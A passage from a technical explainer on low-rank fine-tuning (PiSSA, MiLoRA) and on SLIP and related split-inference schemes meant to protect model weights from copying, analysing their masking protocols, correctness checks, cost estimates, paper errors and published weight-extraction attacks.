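The ranking reverses, and PiSSA's own score doesn't move. PiSSA's settings use a very small learning rate, and the mathematics of the thin factors shows why this would favour it. Let $G$ be the gradient of the training error with respect to $W$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the factors are $B = U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $A = \Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$, where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold only the trained components, one small step of gradient descent changes their product by about

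$$-\eta\,\big(G\,V\Sigma V^\top + U\Sigma U^\top G\big).$$

Each component learns at a speed proportional to its singular value, so one with a singular value of 50 learns 5,000 times faster than one with a singular value of 0.01. The AdamW optimiser, which Meng and colleagues used, rescales the steps and narrows this gap but doesn't close it. PiSSA's lead under its own settings therefore probably comes mostly from a larger effective learning rate, and it isn't good evidence that the largest components are the best place to store new skills. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) argues more generally that plain LoRA may be enough once the learning rate is right.

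MiLoRA's results are more informative about what the largest components already hold. Wang, Li and colleagues measured forgetting by how well each fine-tuned model predicted the original model's next-token probabilities on Wikipedia text. Converted to perplexity, where higher means more forgetting, PiSSA scored about 430, LoRA 26 and MiLoRA 13. In the one query matrix they examined, LoRA's change was larger than PiSSA's, but it lay in directions where the original matrix is weak, while PiSSA's lay where it is strong. At least in this case, the direction of the change mattered more for forgetting than its size.

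This fits the deletion experiments, since deleting or retraining the largest components damages general language ability. The evidence about the smallest components is weaker. When Wang, Li and colleagues started from randomly chosen components, GSM8K accuracy was 63.2%, close to the 64.0% for the smallest and above the 60.7% for the largest. A random draw from thousands of components will consist almost entirely of ones that are neither among the largest nor the smallest, so avoiding the largest seems to matter more than choosing the smallest.

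Later results on newer models are mixed. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught Qwen-2.5-7B the contents of blog posts. Training along the smallest directions scored 75.6, compared with 73.8 for random directions, and also beat training along the largest. But *Least but not Last* (2026) found several cases where neither PiSSA nor MiLoRA gave the best balance between learning the new task and remembering old ones, and it proposes training components from the middle of the spectrum.

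Both methods did badly in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from whether its answers pass an automatic check. According to *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), training with PiSSA collapsed, while MiLoRA drifted back to the largest components. The smallest singular values are so close to zero that MiLoRA's factors start out tiny, as expected from the formula above, and the gradient soon pulls the update towards the largest components. Starting training in the smallest components therefore doesn't guarantee that the largest ones stay unchanged.

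## How can two machines run the two parts together?

Every multiplication by a split matrix needs both parts, so two machines that hold one part each have to exchange vectors for every token. Those vectors can reveal the weights that the split is meant to hide. SLIP, the Microsoft design from 2024, therefore combines the split with a protocol that disguises these vectors. *SLIP-SEC* adds a security proof and a test that detects false results.

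Most of the techniques in SLIP are older. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) lets an enclave, a protected area of a processor, hand its matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics card without revealing the user's data to the card. The card has all the weights in Slalom, whereas SLIP protects some of the weights but gives both machines the prompt and the answer.

The trusted machine might be the model owner's server, and the untrusted one a customer's laptop. The trusted machine applies the retained parts and computes the nonlinear function that follows each split matrix. The untrusted machine applies the other parts and runs every matrix that the owner left whole. Refael and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls the untrusted machine, can submit prompts freely and knows the protocol in detail.

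### The simple exchange and its leak

Take one split matrix $W = W_k + R$, where $R$ is the residual part, with input vector $a$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ after it. The obvious protocol has three steps:

1. The trusted machine sends $a$ to the untrusted one and computes $W_k a$ itself.
2. The untrusted machine returns $Ra$.
3. The trusted machine adds the two results, applies $\sigma$ and uses the outcome as the input to the next matrix.

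The answer is correct, but the attacker sees both $a$ and the next input, $\sigma(Wa)$. If $\sigma$ can be undone, each token gives $m$ linear equations for the $mn$ unknown entries of $W$, so $n$ tokens with linearly independent inputs determine $W$. For a matrix with 4096 columns, one long prompt could be enough. The attacker can then subtract $R$ from $W$ to get the retained part.

An SVD split makes the attack even easier. The residual part maps the $k$ withheld input directions to zero, so an attacker can identify them up to rounding error. The attacker then lacks only the effect of $W$ on those directions, and can recover it from about $k$ tokens.

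For the two-by-two matrix from the first section, an attacker needs only one input and its result to recover the retained part. The residual part has rows $(2,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and sends $(1,-1)$ to zero. Suppose the input is $(3,1)$, which is $2\cdot(1,1) + (1,-1)$. The residual part gives $(8,-4)$, and the attacker sees $(12,4)$ arrive as the next input. The difference, $(4,8)$, must be the retained part's output for $(1,-1)$. This determines the retained part completely, because it has rank one and the attacker already knows its input direction.

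### The masked exchange

The protocol fixes this by adding random numbers to $a$ before sending it and removing their effect afterwards. To do this exactly, it rounds all weights and activations to whole numbers and keeps only their remainders after division by a large prime $p$. Remainders above $p/2$ stand for negative numbers, so modulo 23 the remainder 19 means $-4$.

Before the user's prompt arrives, the trusted machine draws a mask $r$, a vector whose entries are uniformly random between 0 and $p-1$. It also computes a correction $c = Rr$. When the real input $a$ comes, the two machines calculate, always modulo $p$,

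$$\tilde a = a + r, \qquad y = R\tilde a, \qquad y - c = R(a+r) - Rr = Ra .$$

The trusted machine does the first and last steps, and the untrusted machine does the multiplication in the middle. The trusted machine then adds $W_k a$ and applies the nonlinear function as before.

Here is the whole exchange for the same residual part and the same input $(3,1)$, with $p = 23$ and the mask $(21,9)$.

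| Step | Machine | Calculation | Result modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the correction | Trusted, in advance | $R(21,9) = (60,-30)$ | $(14,16)$ |
| Mask the input | Trusted | $(3,1)+(21,9) = (24,10)$ | $(1,10)$ |
| Multiply | Untrusted | $R(1,10) = (22,-11)$ | $(22,12)$ |
| Remove the mask | Trusted | $(22,12)-(14,16)$ | $(8,-4)$ |

Adding the retained part's $(4,8)$ gives $(12,4)$, exactly what the full matrix gives.

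This works only if the true result lies between $-p/2$ and $p/2$. With $p = 13$, the 8 would come back as $-5$. Refael and colleagues require only that the result's absolute value be less than the modulus, which is too weak when results can be negative. For example, with a modulus of 23, both $-4$ and 19 meet this condition but leave the same remainder.

In its summary of SLIP, Microsoft promises "zero accuracy degradation". That is true relative to the same whole-number model run on one machine, but rounding a model to whole numbers can reduce accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh rounded weights and inputs to multiples of 1/256, used $p = 2^{24}-3$ and lost less than 0.5% accuracy on image classifiers. Language models may be harder to round, since one number format has to cover both their massive activations and their ordinary ones. The SLIP experiments don't include the masked protocol, so they don't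 settle this question.

Masking also reduces the benefit of low precision. The masked numbers fill the whole range up to $p$ even if the originals fit in 8 bits, so the untrusted device needs wide arithmetic for every multiplication. Slalom used double precision for this.

### What the attacker can learn from the traffic

For any given input $a$, the message $\tilde a$ equals a particular vector $v$ only if the mask was $v - a$. Every mask is equally likely, so

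$$P(\tilde a = v \mid a) = \frac{1}{p^{\,n}}$$

for every $a$ and every $v$. The message has the same distribution whatever the input was. In the example, the attacker sees $(1,10)$, which fits all 529 possible inputs equally well. The input could have been $(0,0)$ with the mask $(1,10)$, or $(5,7)$ with the mask $(19,3)$.

The argument holds only if every vector gets a new mask. If the trusted machine used one mask for two different inputs, an attacker could subtract the two messages to get the difference between the inputs. The trusted machine must also add the mask before taking the remainder. One formula in the SLIP paper takes the remainder of the mask alone. In the example, the trusted machine would then send 24. The largest possible mask entry is 22, so the attacker could rule out 0 and 1 as the first input number. The paper's proof takes the remainder of the sum, and so does *SLIP-SEC*.

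The security proof in *SLIP-SEC* builds on this. It uses a simulator that is given only the prompt, the answer and the residual parts, and that replaces each masked vector with random numbers. An attacker couldn't tell the simulated traffic from the real traffic, so the real traffic adds nothing to what the residual parts and ordinary queries reveal. All the remaining risk lies in whether the split itself is safe.

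In practice the trusted machine would generate masks from a short secret seed instead of true randomness. The guarantee then holds only against attackers who can't break the random number generator, which is the usual standard in cryptography.

### Choosing which matrices to split

The proof in *SLIP-SEC* covers a simple network in which every matrix goes through the protocol. The first matrix needs no mask, since its input is the prompt, which both machines know. SLIP as designed for language models splits only some matrices, so the proof does not directly cover it.

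In SLIP's procedure for a whole network, the trusted machine sends the unmasked activation whenever the next matrix is not split. The untrusted machine then runs the unsplit matrices and returns the unmasked activation when it reaches the next split one. If a single split matrix sits between two unsplit ones, the attacker sees its unmasked input and output. Masking therefore doesn't protect that matrix, and the attacker can again use the linear equations from the simple exchange.

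Split matrices therefore have to come in unbroken runs. Refael and colleagues describe a split as a list that gives each split matrix's layer, its type and the number of components to withhold. They prefer to split whole layers at the beginning and end of the model, which fits this requirement. One of their versions splits the first five and the last five layers, giving two unbroken runs.

Even so, the attacker sees the true token vectors that leave the fifth layer and those that enter the fifth-to-last. The attacker therefore has an input and an output for each five-layer piece, for every token of every prompt. A safe split is supposed to give someone copying the model no more information than ordinary query access to the whole model would, and these vectors give much more. SLIP's proof covers the masked messages and the final answer but not these unmasked messages. Splitting all the layers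 in between could close the gap, but it would multiply the traffic.

For a given amount of traffic, withholding many components from a few matrices is better than withholding a few components from many. The machines exchange vectors of the same length whatever the split rank is, so withholding more components from a matrix only adds some arithmetic on the trusted machine.

### Attention layers

The protocol applies directly to a feed-forward sublayer, one matrix after another. Attention needs an extra step because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. The untrusted machine can't do this multiplication on masked data because the masks would multiply each other, and no correction prepared in advance would remove them.

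SLIP therefore uses two exchanges. In the first, the trusted machine obtains the true queries and keys, then computes the attention weights itself. In the second, it sends a masked vector for the value matrix. The paper's diagram shows the attention weights being masked directly, which can't be right because they have the wrong shape for that matrix. The protocol works if the trusted machine first uses the weights to mix the token vectors, then masks the result. This gives the same result as the usual order because $(AX)W^V = A(XW^V)$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and the rows of $X$ are the token vectors.

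It seems simpler to fetch the values together with the queries and keys. All three matrices have the same input, so one masked vector works for all three, with a separate correction for each. The trusted machine then mixes the values as usual. In a Llama layer, the two feed-forward matrices that share an input can also share a message. The layer's seven matrices then take four exchanges: one for the queries, keys and values, one for the attention output, and two for the feed-forward sublayer.

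### Catching false results

Besides listening, an attacker could return a wrong product to spoil the answer or probe the model. For example, adding a large number to every entry of $y$ would make them all positive, so a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, would leave them unchanged. The later layers would then process an activation that no ordinary prompt could produce.

*SLIP-SEC* adds a test based on a 1977 result by Rūsiņš Freivalds. In advance, the trusted machine draws $k$ random check vectors, stores them as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and computes $V = ZR$. (Here $k$ counts check vectors, not singular components.) When the product $y$ comes back, the trusted machine tests whether

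$$Zy = V\tilde a \pmod p .$$

If $y$ is correct, both sides equal $ZR\tilde a$. The example uses a single check vector, $(5,7)$, for which $V = (3,3)$. With the message $(1,10)$, the right side is $3 + 30 = 33$, or 10 modulo 23. With the correct product $(22,12)$, the left side is $110 + 84 = 194$, which is also 10 modulo 23. If the untrusted machine returns $(22,13)$ instead, the left side is 201, or 17 modulo 23, and the trusted machine stops the run.

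A false result passes only if its error happens to give zero when multiplied by the check vector, and this has a probability of one in $p$. With $k$ independent check vectors the probability is $1/p^k$. Adding up over $L$ matrices, the chance that the trusted machine accepts any false result in a run is at most

$$\frac{L}{|\mathbb F|^k},$$

where $|\mathbb F|$ is the number of possible remainders, which is $p$. For 70 matrices and $p = 2^{31}-1$, one check vector gives a chance of about one in 31 million, and two give about one in $7 \times 10^{16}$. Each check vector costs $m+n$ multiplications per token, as much as one more retained component, so the test is cheap next to a retained part of 50 components.

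The check vectors in the *SLIP-SEC* test never leave the trusted machine, so an attacker has no test inputs to look for. The system Soter instead hides test inputs with known answers among the real ones, and builds each test input by mixing ten stored vectors. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that an attacker can learn which vectors are mixtures of the ten, answer those correctly and falsify the rest.

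In a partly split model, the test covers the products that the untrusted machine computes on request, but not the layers it runs alone. An attacker can send any vector as the output of those layers. Together with the open messages, this would let them choose any input to the last five layers and read the result.

### How long an exchange takes

Refael and colleagues estimate SLIP's speed by calculation. They treat Llama 2 7B as 224 matrices of size 4096 by 4096, seven in each of 32 layers. They split the 70 matrices in ten of these layers and withhold 50 components from each matrix. The prompt has 32 tokens, and the estimate covers one pass through the model, which produces the first token of the reply.

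In that pass the full model takes 240.5 billion operations. The trusted machine's share is

$$2\,l_d\,b\,(mk + nk + 2nl_v + 1.5n) \approx 3.7 \text{ billion},$$

or 1.5%. Here $l_d = 70$ is the number of split matrices, $b = 32$ the number of tokens and $l_v = 50$ the number of stored vectors that go into each mask. Nearly half of this work is applying the retained parts, and most of the rest is preparing masks. The total time comes to 222 ms, of which 150 ms is computing on the untrusted device, 71 ms is communication and less than 1 ms is computing on the trusted card.

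The communication figure doesn't follow from the paper's own formula. The machines exchange two vectors per split matrix and token, plus the initial input, so the number of values is

$$n\,b\,(2l_d+1) = 4096 \times 32 \times 141 \approx 18.48 \text{ million}.$$

The paper's table gives 1.848 million values, but the correct count is 18.48 million. At 4 bytes each, these come to 74 megabytes, which take 3 seconds to send at the assumed 25 megabytes per second. The published time is too short for the smaller count alone to explain. It is close to the result of also reading the "4b" in the parameter table as 4 bits, although the table describes the values as 32-bit numbers. Together, these two errors would make the transfer look 80 times faster than it is.

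The estimate also includes the 35 ms network delay only once, but each exchange has to finish before the next can start, because the trusted machine needs the result to compute the next input. The table below assumes one exchange per split matrix and a round-trip delay of 35 ms.

| | Published estimate | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on the untrusted device | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Computing on the trusted card | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms |
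| Sending the values | 36 ms | 2,957 ms |
| Network delay | 35 ms | 2,450 ms |
| Total | 222 ms | about 5,600 ms |

If the 35 ms applies to each direction separately, the delay doubles to about 5 seconds. Grouping the matrices into four exchanges per layer would cut it to 1.4 seconds.

Writing the reply is worse because each further token needs another pass through the model, and the delay is the same whether the machines send one vector at a time or 32. With 70 round trips, a token takes about 2.5 seconds, and a 100-token reply takes over four minutes. Grouping the exchanges would reduce the time to about 1.5 seconds per token. By the same estimate, the untrusted device could run an unsplit model at about 5 ms per token.

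The estimate also leaves out some of the trusted machine's work, because it treats the model as plain matrices without attention. In a split layer, the trusted machine has to compare each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and then mix their values. With 1,000 tokens of context and ten split layers, this takes about 164 million operations per new token, more than the 116 million in the published estimate. The total would still be under 4% of the model's work.

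The split used for these estimates withholds 50 components per matrix. It is weaker than the splits that Refael and colleagues found hard to repair, which withheld 200. Withholding 200 raises the trusted share from 1.5% to 3.8% and leaves the traffic unchanged.

These delays rule out conversation over the internet, but they matter less for summarising or indexing documents overnight, which Refael and colleagues suggest. They also suggest putting the trusted part in an enclave, which would have much more bandwidth to the untrusted processor. Within one computer, a link of 25 gigabytes per second would carry the 74 megabytes in 3 ms. Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom for this arrangement and judged that sending about 50 megabytes per run between separate computers would be prohibitive. On image classifiers, their masked and checked version ran 4 to 11 times as fast as keeping the whole computation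 in the enclave.

### The price of a fresh mask

The 1.5% figure leaves out most of the computation that secure masks require. Each mask $r$ needs its own correction $c = Rr$, which means multiplying by the full residual matrix $R$. Trusted hardware has to do this multiplication, since anyone who knows $r$ can remove the mask. So the trusted machine does in advance the same multiplication by $R$ that it later hands to the other machine.

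For 70 matrices and 32 tokens, the corrections take 75 billion operations, or 31% of the work of running the full model. The trusted machine then does about a third of the full model's work in total, so the protocol cuts the owner's computing by a factor of three instead of 65. If the owner splits every matrix, as the proof in *SLIP-SEC* assumes, preparing the masks takes as much arithmetic as running the model.

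Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computation. They call a protocol efficient if the trusted machine does at most about a tenth of the work of running the model alone, but they count only the work done while the protocol runs. Preparation lets the owner choose when to do the rest. Tramèr and Boneh describe the benefit this way for data that arrives at irregular times and then needs quick processing. An owner would gain much less from preparation if their servers were always busy than if they stood idle at night.

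The corrections also take up 1.1 megabytes per token for 70 matrices at 4 bytes per number, so 1,000 tokens need more than a gigabyte. Slalom encrypts the corrections and keeps them in untrusted memory. The masks need no storage because the trusted machine can regenerate them from the seed.

SLIP's cost estimate avoids the full multiplications by a shortcut. For each mask, the trusted machine combines 50 noise vectors, and it can combine their corrections in the same proportions, because

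$$R\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j n_j\Big) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(R n_j).$$

Once the products $Rn_j$ are stored, a new mask and its correction each take only 50 scaled additions. But these masks don't meet the theorem's condition that all $p^{4096}$ possible masks be equally likely, because 50 coefficients can produce at most $p^{50}$ masks from a given set of vectors.

A two-dimensional example shows how secrecy is lost. Suppose the only stored vector is $(1,2)$, so every mask is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$ for some random $\alpha$. If the input is $(3,1)$, the attacker sees $(3+\alpha,\, 1+2\alpha)$. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 5 whatever $\alpha$ is, so the attacker learns one exact equation about the input.

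With 50 fixed vectors in 4096 dimensions, an attacker who knows the masks' subspace gets 4,046 such equations and lacks only 50. Finding the subspace is not hard, because the same prompt always produces the same activations. Submitting it repeatedly and subtracting the messages therefore leaves differences between masks, and 50 independent differences span the subspace. Drawing the 50 vectors from a much larger store would block this direct attack, but the masks would still be far from uniform, and the proof would not apply.

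Saini and colleagues used this kind of attack on a scheme like TransLinkGuard, another system that hides a model's weights from the graphics card. In their simulation, which used masks built from stored vectors, they recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. They list SLIP among the systems with the same pattern of masking, outsourcing and unmasking, but did not attack it. *SLIP-SEC* requires a new uniform mask for every vector, which would defeat this attack.

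They also measured the delay that leads designers to take the shortcut. With a 128-token prompt, the enclave took 3.61 seconds to produce the first token when it mixed stored vectors, and 187 seconds when it computed each correction afresh. Preparing the fresh corrections beforehand would avoid the wait, but they would still have to be computed.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) also uses this shortcut, in a design meant to protect users' prompts from a cloud provider that holds the weights. It mixes its masks from a base with fewer vectors than the data has dimensions. It gives that base to the cloud's graphics card, so the card can find the combinations that cancel the masks without first collecting any traffic.

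## Does withholding the largest components keep a model from being copied?

*SLIP-SEC* proves that when every matrix goes through the masked exchange, an attacker learns nothing from the traffic that they couldn't learn from the residual part and ordinary queries. SLIP therefore protects the model only if holding the residual part gives the attacker no real advantage over a customer who can only query the model.

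*SLIP-SEC* assumes this condition, and Refael and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis about all large language models, but neither SLIP paper proves it. Refael and colleagues call SLIP "provably secure", but the proof covers only the messages.

### What counts as a safe split

*SLIP-SEC* defines safety by comparing two attackers. It first measures a model by its risk, the average error on some task, and calls a copy $M'$ an $\epsilon$-approximation of the model $M$ if

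$$\text{risk}(M') \le (1+\epsilon)\,\text{risk}(M), \qquad 0 \le \epsilon \le 1 .$$

Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 6.24 on WikiText-2, which is an average error of $\ln 6.24 \approx 1.83$. A copy with $\epsilon = 0.1$ could have a perplexity of up to 7.5, and one with $\epsilon = 1$ could go up to 39. (The 2024 paper has $1-\epsilon$ in this formula, so a copy would have to be better than the original. *SLIP-SEC* corrects the sign.)

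A split is safe if, whenever an efficient attacker can build an $\epsilon_1$-approximation from the residual part and queries, another efficient attacker can build an $\epsilon_2$-approximation from queries alone, with $\epsilon_2 \approx \epsilon_1$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

Under this definition, people can still copy a safely split model by asking it enough questions. Refael and colleagues acknowledge this, citing published attacks, and say that the only known defences are ad hoc, such as limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers. The split does help the owner limit queries. Every token needs the trusted machine, so the owner can count a customer's queries and cut the customer off, which would be impossible if the customer had the whole model.

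The proof in the 2024 paper does not account for this limit. It concludes that no attacker can rebuild the model if the split is safe. But the definition implies only that an attacker who can rebuild the model could have done about as well without the residual part.

The definition also ignores the cost of an attack. Suppose someone could train a near-perfect imitation on the model's answers for ten million dollars. This takes polynomial time, so the definition counts every split of that model as safe, even one that withholds nothing. In a footnote, *SLIP-SEC* suggests another reading, in which an attacker is efficient only if the attack takes much less computation than training the model from scratch. Under this reading, a split that withholds nothing is no longer safe if imitation takes too much computation to count as efficient. But an attack that takes a thousandth of the training computation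 is still treated the same as one that takes a tenth. An owner would want to know how much less it costs to make a copy of a given quality with the residual part than without it.

Experiments can show that a split is unsafe but can't show that it is safe, because the definition covers every possible attacker. The repair experiment on Phi-2 tested one kind of attacker, who trained on a public data set and never queried the full model.

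### What an attacker can read off the residual part

In the two-by-two example, the residual part gives away the hidden input direction, $(1,-1)$, by sending it to zero. It gives away the hidden output direction too. All its outputs are multiples of $(2,-1)$, and output directions are perpendicular to one another, so the hidden one must be $(1,2)$. The attacker then knows that the retained part has the form

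$$W_1 = c\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and lacks only the number $c$, which is 2. It takes three numbers to specify a two-by-two matrix of rank one, and the attacker gets two of them from the residual part.

Refael and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single withheld component. In a square matrix with $n$ components, the other $n-1$ output directions stay visible, and only one direction is perpendicular to all of them. They conclude that the trusted machine has to hold at least two components.

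They also give an incorrect rule for finding the missing singular value. It equates the sum of a matrix's singular values with its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The two are equal for symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, but not in general. The trace of the example matrix is $4 - 5 = -1$, while its singular values sum to 9.49. Even where the rule holds, the attacker can compute only the trace of the residual part, which doesn't include the missing value. Their conclusion still holds, because an attacker who lacks one number can try different values and compare the results with the full model's answers.

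The same reasoning works for any split rank. It needs only elementary linear algebra, although neither SLIP paper carries it through. Take a square matrix of full rank and withhold $k$ components. The residual part sends a $k$-dimensional space of inputs to zero, and there is a $k$-dimensional space of outputs that it never reaches. An attacker can compute both spaces. Let the columns of $V_0$ and $U_0$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span them. The retained part must then be

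$$W_k = U_0\, M\, V_0^\top$$

for some $k$ by $k$ table $M$. The attacker doesn't know which hidden inputs lead to which hidden outputs, but that information fits in $k^2$ numbers. Specifying an arbitrary $m$ by $n$ matrix of rank $k$ takes $k(m+n-k)$ numbers. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with 50 withheld components, the unknowns fall from 407,100 to 2,500.

The paper's count for two or more withheld components is $n-k+1$, which is 4,047 here. This can't be right, because the count shrinks as the owner withholds more components.

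Elongated matrices hide more. A 4096 by 11,008 matrix sends at least 6,912 dimensions of its input space to zero even before the split. The attacker can't tell the 50 withheld input directions from these. The number of unknowns for a matrix of full rank is therefore

$$k\big(|m-n| + k\big).$$

In Llama 2 7B, nearly all the unknowns are therefore in the feed-forward matrices. The table gives the number of unknowns for ten split layers with 50 components withheld per matrix.

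| | Numbers needed to specify the retained parts | Numbers still unknown given the residual parts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 attention matrices, 4096 by 4096 | 16.3 million | 0.1 million |
| 30 feed-forward matrices, 4096 by 11,008 | 22.6 million | 10.4 million |
| Total | 38.9 million | 10.5 million |

### Rounding noise

These counts assume exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding errors make the residual part map the hidden directions to small outputs instead of exactly zero. An attacker can identify the hidden directions only if the residual part maps the other directions to clearly larger outputs.

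The made-up matrix with a steep start and a long body gives a rough idea of the effect. Its singular values fall in a straight line to zero, so some of its components are very weak. If the owner stores the residual part at 4 bits per entry, rounding gives a hidden direction an output of length about 0.12. About 250 of the residual part's own components are weaker than that, so the 50 hidden directions can only be narrowed down to about 300 candidates. This raises the number of unknowns from 2,500 to about $50 \times (300 + 300 - 50) = 27{,}500$. At 8 bits, only about 16 components are weak enough to be confused with the hidden directions, which leaves about 4,100 unknowns, and at 16 bits rounding hides almost nothing.

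Rounding conceals less when a matrix is far from square. The smallest singular values of such a matrix are usually well above zero, so the hidden directions on its shorter side still stand out.

### From fewer unknowns to a working copy

An attacker who lacks only a few of the model's numbers still doesn't have a copy. The masks hide the inputs and outputs of each split matrix, so the attacker sees only the model's final answers. All 70 unknown tables affect those answers together, through many nonlinear steps, so the attacker has to find them by training, starting from a model that performs no better than chance. The attacker gets direct evidence about the split layers only where SLIP sends unmasked vectors to and from unsplit layers.

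Each token of a reply also carries at most 15 bits of information if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so finding 10.5 million numbers to 16-bit precision would take at least 11 million tokens of replies. A useful copy needs less precision, so it could take fewer. An attacker who sees the probabilities of all possible next tokens, instead of only the chosen one, also learns far more from each reply.

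Even so, the count weakens the case for a safe split. A split is safe only if having the residual part brings someone no closer to a good copy than query access alone. That is hard to believe for Llama 2 7B, because the residual part lacks only about 0.15% of the model's numbers, while someone with only query access has to train an entire model. This does not refute the assumption, because neither SLIP paper tests whether starting from the residual part makes the model easier to copy.

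The repair experiment provides little evidence about this because it did not use the hidden directions, which greatly narrow the search. An ordinary rank-8 LoRA addition to a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers, 26 times the number of unknowns, but its rank is too low to reproduce a retained part of rank 50.

### Hiding weights behind low-rank masks

Several related designs give the untrusted processor all the weights, disguised with a random mask. They keep this mask secret instead of the model's largest components. The trusted side is usually an enclave on the customer's device.

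Xiong, Sun and colleagues, in *LoRO*, add a low-rank matrix $AB^\top$ to each weight matrix. The untrusted processor multiplies by the disguised matrix, and the enclave removes the mask's effect:

$$(W + AB^\top)x - A(B^\top x) = Wx .$$

*LoRO* divides the work as an SVD split does, with thin matrices on the trusted side and a full table on the other. Masking every weight with independent random noise would be safer, but the enclave would then have to multiply by a full-size mask. Xiong and colleagues estimate that this would increase delay a hundredfold and, for a 7-billion-parameter model, need several gigabytes of secure memory on devices that typically have 128 megabytes. They report that *LoRO* takes 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference and reduces a copier's accuracy to 0.94 times that of an attacker with only query access.

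ArrowCloak, from the 2025 paper *Game of Arrows*, disguises the weight matrix by rescaling each column, adding a different multiple of one shared random direction to each, and shuffling the columns.

Attacks in two 2026 papers defeated these designs. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that seven published schemes all disguise weights with some combination of a low-rank mask, a sparse mask, rescaling and shuffling. Their attack, Collapse, targets the general combination. They tested it on ten pairings of a model with a classification task, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

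| What the attacker has | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Public base model and a little task data only | 62.5% |
| The above, plus weights disguised by *LoRO* | 90.6% |
| The above, plus weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| The undisguised weights | 91.1% |

Collapse assumes that the owner made the secret model by fine-tuning a public one, and that the attacker can identify that base model. The attacker also needs labelled task data equal to at most 1% of the training set, and several versions of the weights under different masks. Many of these schemes change their masks regularly as a precaution, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this can help the attacker, who can compare differently masked copies of the same weights.

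*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents ArrowRevelio, an attack that targets only ArrowCloak. It needs the exact public base model and one disguised copy of the weights, but no queries or task data. On six model-task pairs, it undid at least 99.92% of the column shuffling. The rebuilt text and image classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack took about 12 seconds on BERT.

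ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights is as hard as learning with errors, a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. Proving this would require showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak in a form similar to learning with errors, which does not show how hard it is to break.

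A mask of low rank $r$ fails because it changes every column only within the same $r$-dimensional space and leaves the rest exposed. An attacker who finds that space can ignore it and work with the rest of each column.

Masks of higher rank are safer but require more resources. Liu and colleagues measured this on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gives about 50% agreement.

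| Rank of the mask | Agreement of the copy with the original | Enclave's arithmetic, relative to doing all the protected multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The mask stops the attack only at the rank where the enclave might as well do all the multiplications itself.

### Models without a public relative

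Collapse and ArrowRevelio both rely on a public base model, but SLIP is mainly meant to protect a company's own foundation model, which may have no public relative. When Liu and colleagues replaced the true base of a GPT-2 classifier with an independently trained GPT-2 model, ArrowRevelio matched 0.09% of the columns instead of 100%. The copy's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 51.8%, about the level of guessing.

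Collapse depends less on the base model. It uses the public weights to undo the shuffling and rescaling, but removes the low-rank mask just by comparing differently masked versions of the weights. *LoRO* doesn't shuffle or rescale, so by the paper's algebra, Collapse would expose its weights even without a related public model, as long as the masks change. The experiments don't test this, because every model in them had a public base.

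An SVD split has no random mask to remove, so neither attack applies to it directly. But the split probably protects very little if the model was fine-tuned from a public one. An attacker could replace the withheld components with the base model's values in the same directions, and the copy would lack only the part of the fine-tuning change that lies in those directions. If the change were spread evenly over a 4096 by 4096 matrix, 50 withheld components would cover about 0.015% of its energy. Real changes aren't spread evenly, so the true share could be much larger, but it would have to be enormously larger to ruin the copy.

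Earlier schemes that keep part of the model in an enclave protected poorly against attackers with public models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, sorted schemes published between 2018 and 2023 into five kinds by what they protect, such as the first layers, the last layers or the largest weights, and tested one scheme of each kind. Copies built from the exposed part were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies built from queries alone, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was protected.

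### Withholding more, or protecting something else

The simplest response is to withhold more components. The number of unknowns grows with the square of $k$, while the trusted machine's work grows only in proportion to $k$. The table is for a 4096 by 4096 matrix with exact arithmetic and leaves out the work of preparing masks.

| Components withheld | Numbers unknown to the attacker | Share of the matrix's numbers | Trusted machine's multiplications, relative to the whole matrix |
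|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.0006% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.015% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 0.24% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 6% | 49% |
| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 25% | 100% |

Withholding 200 components instead of 50 leaves the attacker with 16 times as many unknowns for four times the work on the trusted machine. But withholding more components can't make a square matrix mostly secret. At the break-even rank, where the trusted machine does as much work as the full matrix needs, the attacker still has the equivalent of three quarters of the numbers.

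An owner could also fill the gap that exposes the hidden directions. In the two-by-two example, the owner could add half of $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ to the residual part and subtract it from the retained part:

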